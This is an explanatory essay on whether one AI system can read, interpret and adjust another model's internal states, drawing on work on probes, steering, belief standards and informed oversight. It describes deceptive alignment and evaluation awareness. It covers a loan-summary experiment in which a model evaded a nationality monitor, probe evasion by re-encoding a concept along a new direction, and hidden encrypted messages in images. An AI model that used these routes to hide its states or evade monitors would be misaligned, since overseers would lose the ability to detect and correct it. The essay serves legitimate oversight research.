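# Can one AI system oversee another's internal states?

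## What overseeing another system's internal states would require

A large language model answers a question by turning the text into numbers, transforming those numbers through many stages of arithmetic, and turning the result back into text. The intermediate numbers are the model's internal states. Its developers can record all of them, but they did not choose what each one represents, and nobody can tell by looking. There are also too many for people to study by hand, so researchers have started to give part of the work to other AI systems. Such a system would read a model's internal states, work out what they represent, and perhaps change them where they depart from what the designers intended. The model being examined is the *target model*, and the human or AI that reads, judges or adjusts its states is the *overseer*.

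### Why good behaviour is not enough

A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters. Training tunes them to minimise a cost function, a formula that scores how far the model's outputs fall from the ones its developers want (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Developers design this process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The score usually depends on outputs alone, so any mechanism that produces the right outputs on the training data does equally well, regardless of how it produces them.

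*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy case. Developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first heads for a door and the second for a red object. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the trained system's own objective match the objective used in training. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the training objective match what the designers want. Developers whose reward for reaching doors was exactly right would have solved the outer problem but could still end up with the agent that seeks red things.

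Strictly, this definition covers only systems that search among options for whatever scores best on an internal objective, and Hubinger and colleagues are clear that many trained networks do nothing of the kind. The practical worry is wider than the definition. An image classifier that has picked up the rule "white means dog", to borrow an example from Hanada, pursues no objective at all, and it is still right for a bad reason. The thing to protect is therefore *designer intent*: what the developers want the model to value, believe and base its decisions on. (In what sense a model has values or beliefs is a question of its own.)

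More testing would expose the agent that seeks red, if the tests included blue doors. A worse case is a model that has an unintended objective and also represents the fact that it is in training. It could give the rewarded outputs throughout training and so keep its objective intact, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. When a model exploits a loophole in its reward, developers can close the loophole, but a better reward does not obviously help here because, as Hanada observes, the model is already doing what is rewarded.

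Tests have a similar weakness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A model has *evaluation awareness* when it represents that it is being tested, whether or not its text mentions this. As evaluation awareness increases, passing a test becomes weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

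Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models may produce the same outputs from the same inputs but compute them in radically different ways. Comparing outputs can't distinguish the models until an input produces different outputs, so an overseer has reason to look inside them.

### What there is to read

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds something to them. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, Barez and colleagues write out one layer as follows:

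$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the lists as they leave layer $\ell$. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The second step (MLP, a small network that treats each token separately) transforms the information already in each token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

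An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights stay fixed between conversations unless somebody retrains it. If each activation holds 4,000 numbers and the model has 50 layers, a passage of 1,000 tokens produces 200 million numbers.

A list of 4,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Most attempts to read activations do this and rely on the assumption that a concept, such as "this request is dangerous", corresponds to a *direction*, a line in the space along which activations shift as the concept gets stronger. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and point to concepts that follow curves or spread across several interacting parts of the space. Under a related hypothesis, superposition, a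 model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a reading along one picks up a little of the others.

An overseer might look at more than activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort the options by their distance from the computation. The activations and the pathways through them are closest. Next comes the raw reasoning that many models write out before answering, often called a chain of thought, then a processed version of it, such as a provider's summary, and last the explanation that a user sees. Each step away can lose something or add something false. A summary might drop the original's hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

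Written reasoning is the serious alternative to activations, because an overseer can read it directly. The model's architecture also gives a reason to think this text is informative. While the model computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write a token and take it in again as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point, so the text works as a kind of memory.

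I'd be tempted to stop there if the argument covered everything, but it covers only reasoning too long to fit inside the layers.

A model can do short chains of reasoning entirely in its activations while its text looks harmless. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the tokens carry their ordinary English meaning.

Overseers can try to cover that gap by reading activations. One such overseer, an *activation reader*, is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them in words. Its weaknesses differ from those of a transcript monitor. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes that an activation reader can report only what is encoded in the activations it receives, and that it can *confabulate*, or produce a fluent but false description.

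### A probe, worked through

The simplest reader is a *probe*, a small classifier that detects one concept from activations and produces no words. To train one, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, run the target model on them, record the activations, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. An easy way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

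Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the fitted direction was $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its length is 1, since $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. A new text produces the activation $h = (2, 1)$. The probe's score is the projection of $h$ onto $v$:

$$h \cdot v = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$$

If the threshold is 1.5, the probe flags this text. Another text, with activation $(1, -0.5)$, scores 0.2 and passes. Real probes often do the same calculation with thousands of numbers instead of two, which takes almost no compute compared with running the target model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that probes also take little compute to retrain and are easy to layer on top of a model that keeps changing.

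In the same toy example, superposition can distort the probe's reading. Suppose the model stores an unrelated concept along the direction $(1, 0)$, and that concept grows by 1. The activation becomes $(3, 1)$ and the probe's score rises to 2.6, although the concept the probe is meant to detect has not changed.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two further limits. A probe finds only concepts that somebody has defined well enough to label, so it will not reveal a problem nobody thought of. It also detects only correlation, and information can be present in an activation without affecting what the model does next. A high score is a reason to suspect that the direction matters, but testing this requires changing the activation and watching the output.

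One common measure of a detector's quality is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if two texts that contain a concept score 2.0 and 0.9, and two that lack it score 1.1 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a positive with a negative. The positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

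AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but using a probe to flag texts requires choosing one. The *false positive rate* is the share of negative cases that the probe flags at the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags neither negative text but misses one of the two positives. At 0.8, it flags both positives but also one of the two negatives, which is a false positive rate of 50%.

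When a probe is used to detect something rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Among a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, a probe that catches every harmful request at a false positive rate of 1% raises 10,100 alarms, of which 100 are real. An operator also cannot count on a threshold set on other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) advises anyone deploying a probe to recalibrate it and measure the false positive rate on their own data.

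### Access, interpretation, adjustment, durability

To keep a model's internal states in line with designer intent, an overseer must be able to obtain those states (access), tell what they mean (interpretation), change them with predictable effects (adjustment), and do all this without losing the ability to read the model afterwards (durability).

Access to another system's internal states is partly a matter of permissions. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and record its activations, while customers of a commercial service often get only text. The overseer also needs the right activation, from a layer and a token where the relevant information is present. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways that monitoring written reasoning can fail: the text omits the information, the text is hard to understand, or the text is clear but the monitor still gets it wrong.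 For activations, an omission is a failure of access, and the other two are failures of interpretation. Access also distinguishes this kind of oversight from the *informed oversight problem*, the difficulty of judging an action without the knowledge that went into it.

Interpretations of a model's internal states are hard to check because there is normally no known correct answer to compare them with. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether its activation reader's explanations are accurate, since nobody knows what an activation actually encodes. Some concepts inside a model may have no natural human description. Even a correct label can mislead, because a direction that tracks deception might be active when the model is deceiving its user or when it is summarising a novel about a swindler. Sharkey and colleagues expect these two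 cases to be hard to tell apart, but add that a detector that flags both would still help to catch actual deception.

The basic tool for adjustment is *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. The usual method adds a multiple of a direction, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the toy example, $\alpha = -2$ turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0.8, -0.6)$ and brings the probe's score to exactly zero. It also cuts the unrelated concept stored along $(1, 0)$ from 2 to 0.8. For adjustment to be predictable, the overseer must avoid such side effects or at least anticipate them. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may work through pathways nobody intended, so an overseer could change a behaviour without understanding what produces it. They also warn that finding the right mechanism does not guarantee control over the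 behaviour.

Durability is the easiest of the four requirements to overlook. Suppose developers reward the model during training for a low probe score. The model could lose the unwanted concept, or it could start representing it along a different direction. If the concept now lies along $(-0.8, 0.6)$ with strength 2, the activation is $(-1.6, 1.2)$ and the old probe's score is zero, so the model gets the same reward as if it had lost the concept. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar worry that directly training a model's written reasoning might make it a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions. *Monitorability* means how well a model's states or behaviour can be read, especially after further training. It can decline even when the probe plays no part in training, since any update to the weights may change the representations on which a reader depends.

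Meeting one requirement does not show that the next is met. Li and colleagues argue this about written reasoning, and propose that researchers mark each link in an oversight claim as supported, unsupported or assumed. The same method suits claims about internal states, because researchers using any one kind of evidence test some requirements and assume others.

| Kind of evidence | Access | Interpretation | Adjustment | Durability |
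|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | Which states would matter | What would make a reading correct | What would count as a correction | Little |
| Formal results | What outputs alone cannot reveal | When rival readings fit equally well | Little | When a model gains by hiding a state |
| Experiments on reading | Usually assumed | Accuracy where the answer is known | Little | Whether a reader survives changes to the model |
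| Experiments on self-report | Whether a model can reach states that outsiders cannot | Accuracy of reports about known states | Little | Whether training keeps reports accurate |
| Steering experiments | Assumed | Whether a state has the effect its label implies | Strength, reliability and side effects | Little |
| Training on readings | Assumed | Whether readings stay accurate under pressure | Whether a change lasts | The most direct test |
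| Audits of frontier models | What developers can obtain in practice | Plausible readings, seldom with a known answer | Occasional trials at full scale | Comparisons between versions |
| Deployed monitors | Cost and coverage | Error rates on real traffic | Little, since most only flag or block | Performance against users who adapt |

Most of the trade-offs in the table are between realism and having known answers to check against. Researchers can train a secret, a goal or a habit into a model and then test whether a reader finds it. Such a *planted trait* lets them count errors, but it may be easier to find than traits that arise in ordinary training. An audit of a frontier model examines traits that were not planted, but it has no answer key for checking the reading. A model that correctly reports its own states may have *privileged access*, an advantage that comes from being that model,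 or may only be guessing as well as an outsider with the same data would. To tell which, researchers have to compare the model's reports with the outsider's guesses.

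## Levels of description, from numbers to beliefs and goals

In a hypothetical case, a bank's AI support assistant receives a record showing that a customer's account is frozen, but tells the customer that it is open. An overseer with a complete recording of the assistant's activations could describe what happened as arithmetic, as a record having no effect on the reply, or as a lie. The bank would most like to know whether the assistant lied, but the recording gives the least direct evidence about that.

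### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels. The *computational* level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. At the computational level, a cash register does addition, which explains why the order of the items doesn't change the total. Its algorithm might add decimal digits column by column or add in binary, and either could be implemented with gears or transistors.

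*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It starts at the computational level because developers chose the training objective and therefore know it. The main objective is to predict the next token, so one would expect a model to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

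At the algorithmic level, a model's errors give clues about how it processes information. Models that take images as input sometimes attach one object's colour to another object's shape, as people do when they take in several objects at once. This suggests that the models represent colour and shape separately and process the objects in parallel. Ku and colleagues define the implementation level as artificial neurons, their connections and the patterns of activity across them.

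The levels are less distinct in a neural network than in a cash register. Ku and colleagues note that networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. This makes sense because nobody wrote the algorithm separately from the weights that carry it out. The boundary between the algorithm and the level above it also blurs when researchers ask which procedure would be best for a system with limited resources, such as how many tokens of reasoning a model should write before it answers.

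Directions in activation space fall on the boundary between the implementation and algorithmic levels. Ku and colleagues list the tools that find them under implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for matrix multiplications and the chips that run them, of which researchers already have essentially complete formal knowledge. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, would class a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge as primarily algorithmic, because it belongs to an account of how the model does something. The distinction matters a lot to an overseer, because a direction is part of an algorithm only if some later step uses it, and a probe alone cannot establish that.

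Angelou and Smith also use an *intentional* level, which describes a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Marr's computational level does not include these. An assistant's objective, such as "give the reply that raters would prefer", applies to every reply, true or false, so knowing it is not enough to identify a lie.

### One false sentence, described five ways

Just before the assistant answers, its state can be described as a list of numbers. The overseer can record every value, rerun the conversation and get the same values again, or change one of them and observe the effect. It could also notice that the list is unusual compared with those from other conversations. But none of this indicates that the numbers have to do with a frozen account.

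To describe the state as a direction, the overseer needs a probe fitted on conversations about frozen and open accounts. With the direction from the earlier toy example, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an activation of $h = (2, 1)$, the score is 2.0, above the threshold of 1.5. This makes it less likely that the record never reached this layer, which would have been an innocent explanation. But the probe may be detecting the word "frozen", and then a customer's question about a refund for frozen peas would also score above the threshold.

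In a description in terms of steps, attention might copy the account's status from the record to the token where the reply begins, and a later layer might combine it with the customer's question and select "open". The overseer can test the second step by *activation patching*, which means replacing an activation with one from another run. Here, it replaces the activation that carries the status with one from a matching conversation about an open account. If the assistant says "open" either way, that suggests the reply does not depend on the status. But an assistant that aimed to make customers think their accounts were open would produce the same result, by telling the truth in one run and lying in the other.

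An explanation of a model's steps can also predict the right replies and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask for *explanatory faithfulness*, meaning that an explanation should closely predict the model's activations at each layer as well as its outputs.

"The assistant believes the account is frozen" leads the overseer to expect much more than this one reply. The assistant should also refuse to schedule a transfer, answer correctly when a bank employee asks, and infer that the customer's card will not work. If all of that happens, the belief is a good summary. But the belief may depend on context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes, so a statement may be honest in one context even if it contradicts the model's answer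 in another. An assistant whose instructions mention a fault in the records system might take the freeze to be an error, or it might treat the whole conversation as a role-play. Even strong evidence of what the assistant believes does not establish what it was trying to achieve.

The reply is intended to mislead only if the model gives it because of its expected effect on the customer's beliefs. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no thought of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent will think, and would act differently if that view changed. Smith and colleagues worry most about this last kind, *tactical deception*, because a model capable of it might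 also work around the tests meant to catch it.

The overseer can look for it by varying what the customer knows. If a customer has just pasted in the bank's freeze notice and the assistant still says the account is open, the assistant looks more like the dog. If it says "open" only to customers who have no way of knowing the account is frozen, the case for intent is stronger. This test requires many versions of the conversation, and a model with evaluation awareness may behave differently in them than it did with the real customer.

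An experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss is harder to interpret. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second instance of the same model, which made the decision. The reward favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It might have been planning to hide something from the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about those groups. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take a separate investigation.

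### What makes an activation pattern a representation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. One of the field's philosophical questions, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), is what determines the content of a model's representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern of activations $h(x)$, computed from an input $x$, represents a property $Z$ only if it carries *information* about $Z$, the model *uses* that information in its task, and *misrepresentation* is possible.

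Information here means mutual information, $I(h(x); Z)$, which measures how much an observer's uncertainty about $Z$ shrinks on seeing the activation. If half of all accounts are frozen, the status of one account is worth one bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both frozen and open accounts shows that the activation carries at least

$$1 - H(0.1) \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits,}$$

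where $H(0.1)$ is the uncertainty that remains when there is a 10% chance of error. A probe that does no better than guessing shows nothing, since some other probe might succeed.

The second criterion separates the information that a model *encodes* from the information it *uses*. Suppose the step that selects the reply reads activations along $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, which tracks whether the customer is hoping for good news, and selects "open" whenever the score is positive. This direction is at right angles to $v$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. With $h = (2, 1)$, the score along $u$ is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$, so the assistant says "open". Subtracting $2v$ removes everything the activation holds about the freeze and, as in the earlier steering example, leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, with a probe score of zero. The score along $u$ is still $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$ and the reply does not change, so this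 step did not use the information about the freeze that the activation encoded.

A later layer could still read along $v$ when a customer asks for a transfer, so any claim that the model does not use this direction has to list the tasks on which somebody checked. The distinction between representing a concept and using it also matters in training, where developers can try to stop a model from acting on a concept without erasing it.

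To test for misrepresentation, the overseer inserts the frozen-account activation into a conversation about an open account. If the assistant then refuses transfers, it has wrongly treated the account as frozen, as we would expect if the activation represents "frozen". The same error could happen without an overseer if the bank had lifted the freeze but the record was a minute out of date. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that misrepresentation be possible because a state that could never be wrong about the account would not be representing it.

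Two experiments that Chalmers recounts in a paper discussed below show how much tests of use can establish. In the first, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations for a black tile on one square to those for a white tile, the network's next moves suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the information the probes had found, though in a small world where the researchers knew the rules and the position. In the second experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave matching travel advice, but when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit had therefore changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower stands.

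### What makes a representation a belief

A representation must meet further conditions to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal marker of the sentences a model treats as true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But on any set of settled facts, the statements that are "true" are also "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners", and a probe could have learned any of these three properties. In earlier work, they examined probes that scored over 80% on statements such as "Paris is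 the capital of France". When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

A check for *coherence* would have exposed that failure. A reading of "the account is frozen" should agree with a reading of "the account is not open", and should stay the same when the wording changes. An overseer can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is too weak to identify beliefs by itself, because "believed by most Westerners" could be about as coherent as "true".

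*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, so a probe fitted on cities and arithmetic can be trusted on bank accounts. Work cited by Herrmann and Levinstein provides some evidence against it, because the direction for truth differed between plain and negated statements about cities. They describe the requirement as pragmatic, since a model that tracked truth in many separate ways would still have a kind of belief, but an overseer could not read it in a new domain.

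The fourth standard, *use*, is that the model uses the representation as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. It picks the umbrella. An experimenter then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model picks the newspaper. Similar results across many tasks would support the claim that the direction represents belief. The test is simple for grammar, because a model should predict "are" after "People", and "is" after an edit from plural to singular. For belief, the right outcome depends on the model's goal, though true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform or to deceive.

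Two of the standards match Harding's criteria, except that accuracy replaces information. Coherence and uniformity are new. Herrmann and Levinstein drop misrepresentation as redundant, since anything that can mark a sentence as true can also mark a false sentence as true.

These standards are demanding, and they are awkward for an overseer because they start by calibrating a reader of the model's beliefs on questions whose answers everyone knows. Oversight is mostly needed where the model has a false belief or nobody knows the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that detecting systematically false beliefs has to come later, and they offer no matching standards for goals.

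### A log of attitudes, or a pattern in behaviour

Goals are central to a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a list of active concepts tells an overseer too little. If a model has the concepts "kill" and "humans" active, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition is not enough, because a model can believe that a war has broken out or have it as a goal. What an overseer needs are *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*: a second system takes in the facts about a model's computation, along with relevant facts about its environment, and produces a running list of its attitudes. For the support assistant, part of a log might read:

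- Judgement (credence 0.97): this customer's account is frozen.
- Goal: the customer believes that the account is open.
- Action: say that the account is open.

If the second line were "Goal: finish this conversation quickly", the same action would be careless instead of deceitful. Nobody can yet build a system that produces such logs, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A complete log may be impossible anyway, since anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. A practical system would log only the attitudes active at the time, or answer queries.

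The best argument that beliefs and goals could be identified from a model's internal states goes back to David Lewis, who in 1974 posed the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. With a person, this is a thought experiment because nobody has all the facts, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about an AI model. They also have partial theories of what gives a state its content. In some theories, content depends on what causes the state, and in others, on what the state brings about. Chalmers observes that researchers already study the causes when they fit probes and the effects when they intervene.

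Current methods fall well short. Probes need labelled examples and do not obviously extend from beliefs to goals. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express an activation as a few active features out of millions, can find concepts nobody was looking for, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals, but it may be false or leave out the attitudes that matter. Chalmers points to one experiment that did get from concepts to propositions. It used probes to find names and countries separately, then another probe to determine which went together, recovering facts like "Greg lives in Italy". This worked for a fixed set of facts in a miniature world.

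Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett doubt that beliefs and goals must correspond to anything inside a system that such a log could record. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines this view, *interpretationism*, roughly as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Dennett's best-known example is a remark by one chess programmer about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board, even though nothing in the program amounted to a sentence saying that it should get its queen out early.

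Interpretationists can hold that beliefs are perfectly real. Dennett imagines Martians who predict every human movement from physics alone. He argues, in a passage that *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes, that they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires. An overseer that had all of an AI system's activations but no terms for beliefs and desires would be in the same position.

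*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) takes the argument that some knowledge cannot be stored as an explicit representation and applies it to neural networks. Suppose a chess program contains an explicit representation of the board. Something still has to choose a move from it, which is nearly the same problem as choosing a move from the board itself. Adding another representation would only repeat the problem. At some point there must be machinery that simply does the right thing, and a rule such as how knights move may exist only in that machinery. If so, an overseer who searched the activations for the rule would not find it, even if the program followed it perfectly.

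In an early reply, *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) agrees that a system can hold information that it nowhere represents. If a fault-finding program checks capacitors only after it has verified the power supply, then once it reaches the capacitors it has the information that the power is fine, though its memory doesn't record this. But Cummins denies that this is belief, because a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in the light of evidence. A rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, then stretch" without believing it. The chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early might even come from its opponents, if good players regularly exploit its weak opening and force the queen out. In that case, Cummins says, getting the queen out early is the opponents' goal. An overseer who wanted to fix the habit would then have no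 goal inside the program to edit.

Interpretationism may also attribute beliefs too freely. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. It suggests that interpretationists adopt a *supplemented* view, on which good interpretation is enough for having beliefs and desires only if further conditions hold. Those conditions could concern internal structure, which would bring the two sides closer together.

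Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, concedes that a system may have attitudes without being built around them, and defines attitudes loosely enough that even a thermostat has goals of a sort. So a thought log would not need a separate vector for each belief. An interpretationist could also keep a log, with entries based on tests of what the assistant does when the customer knows about the freeze, when a bank employee asks, or when a transfer is at stake. Activations would be one more source of predictions.

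Neither view currently gives an overseer much help with the harder question of which goals to attribute to a system. Smith and colleagues, who take Dennett's side, point out that people can often guess an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if they know the other two. With animals, an observer can safely assume desires that come from hunger and fear. With language models, both the beliefs and the desires are in doubt, and in plain conversation the only actions are words. An assistant that can also move money is easier to interpret, because it can do something that contradicts what it says.

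### When the parts might be agents too

We can usefully treat a company as an agent, and its departments as agents too, with aims that partly conflict. *Hierarchical agency* is the idea that minds, and perhaps AI models, have the same structure. If the assistant does, it might have given the false reply because a part that favours pleasing customers overrode a part that favours accuracy. An overseer who found a goal in one part would then learn little about the goal of the whole.

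A small game shows that the parts of a system can have clear goals even when the whole does not. Two components each choose A or B. One wins if the choices match, the other wins if they differ, and each expects its opponent to anticipate any fixed choice. A fixed choice is therefore worth 0 to either component, while tossing a coin is worth 0.5. Both toss coins, and each component's goal of winning explains why. Treated as a single agent, the pair produces AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each. Whatever values this agent puts on the four outcomes, their average cannot be higher than the best of them. Always choosing the best outcome would do at least as well, so no goal makes the pair's actual behaviour uniquely best.

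The objection is that the components of a mind are usually poor candidates for agents. Departments have staff who can reason about the rest of the company, but a direction that grows stronger when a customer sounds anxious has nothing comparable. Saying that it "wants" the customer to be happy predicts nothing beyond what a description of its behavior already predicts, and may explain nothing either. In a later review of his essay, Lewis Smith warns of the *homunculus* fallacy, which is explaining a mind by putting a smaller mind inside it. For example, saying that a model understands a concept by activating a feature leaves open how the feature understands it.

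The objection seems right for directions and single layers. It is weaker when the parts are whole models, as in the loan experiment, where one instance writes summaries and another makes decisions. Each instance has its own inputs and could be tested for beliefs separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that systems of several agents, like a flock of birds or a market, may have properties that studying each agent does not explain. So an overseer that found no prejudice in either instance would not have shown that the pair treats applicants fairly.

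### From vectors to intentions

Angelou and Smith describe the underlying problem as how intentional descriptions relate to algorithmic ones. Some researchers hope to detect states such as strategic deception by understanding a network's algorithm in enough detail. This requires a regular connection between the two levels, and nobody has shown that there always is one. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is just a giant table of stored replies. Some replies might look like strategic lies, but they would share no internal feature that a detector could find. Such a table could never exist at full size. A more realistic example is a program that picks each move by search, which could favour a certain kind of trick without containing anything that represents it.

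The connection may be simple for some states. A commenter on Angelou and Smith's post grants this, citing the single direction that researchers have found for refusing requests, but objects to assuming that every state of interest will have one. Another comment points out that the problem arises even for a plain probe. Somebody has to decide which examples count as lying before fitting the probe, and they normally decide by looking at behaviour. Lying also means saying what one believes to be false, so labelling an example as a lie already assumes something about what the model believes.

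Designers state their intent in terms of beliefs and goals. The bank's developers might write that the assistant should want customers to know the true state of their accounts. The overseer has the activation $h$, the direction $v$ and a choice of how much of $v$ to add or subtract. Suppose it runs a lie detector that compares the account status encoded along $v$ with the status in the reply. The detector flags the original conversation, and the overseer responds by subtracting $2v$. The activation no longer encodes the freeze, so the detector finds no mismatch, and as far as this activation shows, the assistant is not saying anything it represents as false. But the step that selects the reply still reads along $u$, and the assistant still tells the customer that the account is open.

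## Formal results on what outputs reveal and what access inside adds

The bank could reward the assistant for true replies without using its activations. But whoever gives the reward has to know which replies are true, and may have less information than the assistant does. A few definitions and proofs address how much an overseer can learn from outputs alone, and how much more it can learn by looking inside.

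### When a smarter overseer still can't judge

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the *informed oversight problem*. An overseer sets an agent's rewards and wants them to favour the actions that are actually best. Even an overseer smarter than the agent can fail at this, because the agent may have chosen its action using thoughts that the overseer never had.

The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* describes a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The agent has to output part of a solution, and the overseer should accept only partial grids that can be completed. The agent solves the whole puzzle and outputs a few of its numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably differ from the agent's, so it doesn't help the overseer check those numbers.

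A partly filled Sudoku grid can obey every rule and still be impossible to complete. Suppose a four-by-four grid, with the numbers 1 to 4 and two-by-two boxes, has 1, 2 at the start of its first row and a 3 in the third cell of its second row. No number repeats in any row, column or box. But the first row still needs a 3, and both of its empty cells are in a box that already has one. A person can see this at once, but on a huge grid, finding out might take a longer search than the overseer has time for. The agent knows the answer because it started from a full solution.

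The second example uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to run backwards. SHA-256, for example, is a common one that turns any data into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the overseer wants a string that the function produces from some 128-bit input beginning with 111. The agent picks such an input and computes the string in a fraction of a second. The overseer sees only the string and would have to search through $2^{125}$ inputs to check it. Since the overseer can't tell a good string from a random one, it has to reward both equally, and the agent gains nothing by doing the task properly.

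In both examples, the agent could settle the matter by showing its work. That fails if the overseer wants a string that does *not* come from any such input. An agent that does as intended picks its bits at random, so it has no short proof that its string is good, even though there could be a short proof that a bad string is bad. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that makes pictures of cats and might hide encrypted messages in the least significant bits, which should be random. Without the key, no overseer, however clever, can tell the pictures with messages from the rest. Oversight of internal states is often more like this than like Sudoku, because a model with no hidden aim has no document to prove it.

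Taylor and colleagues also discuss Christiano's suggestion that the agent produce a report with each action. A system that writes novels might attach a list of the books it had copied from, and would earn credit for an informative list even if the list got the novel rejected. Nobody knows how to design such a report to cover misbehaviour that the developers have not thought of.

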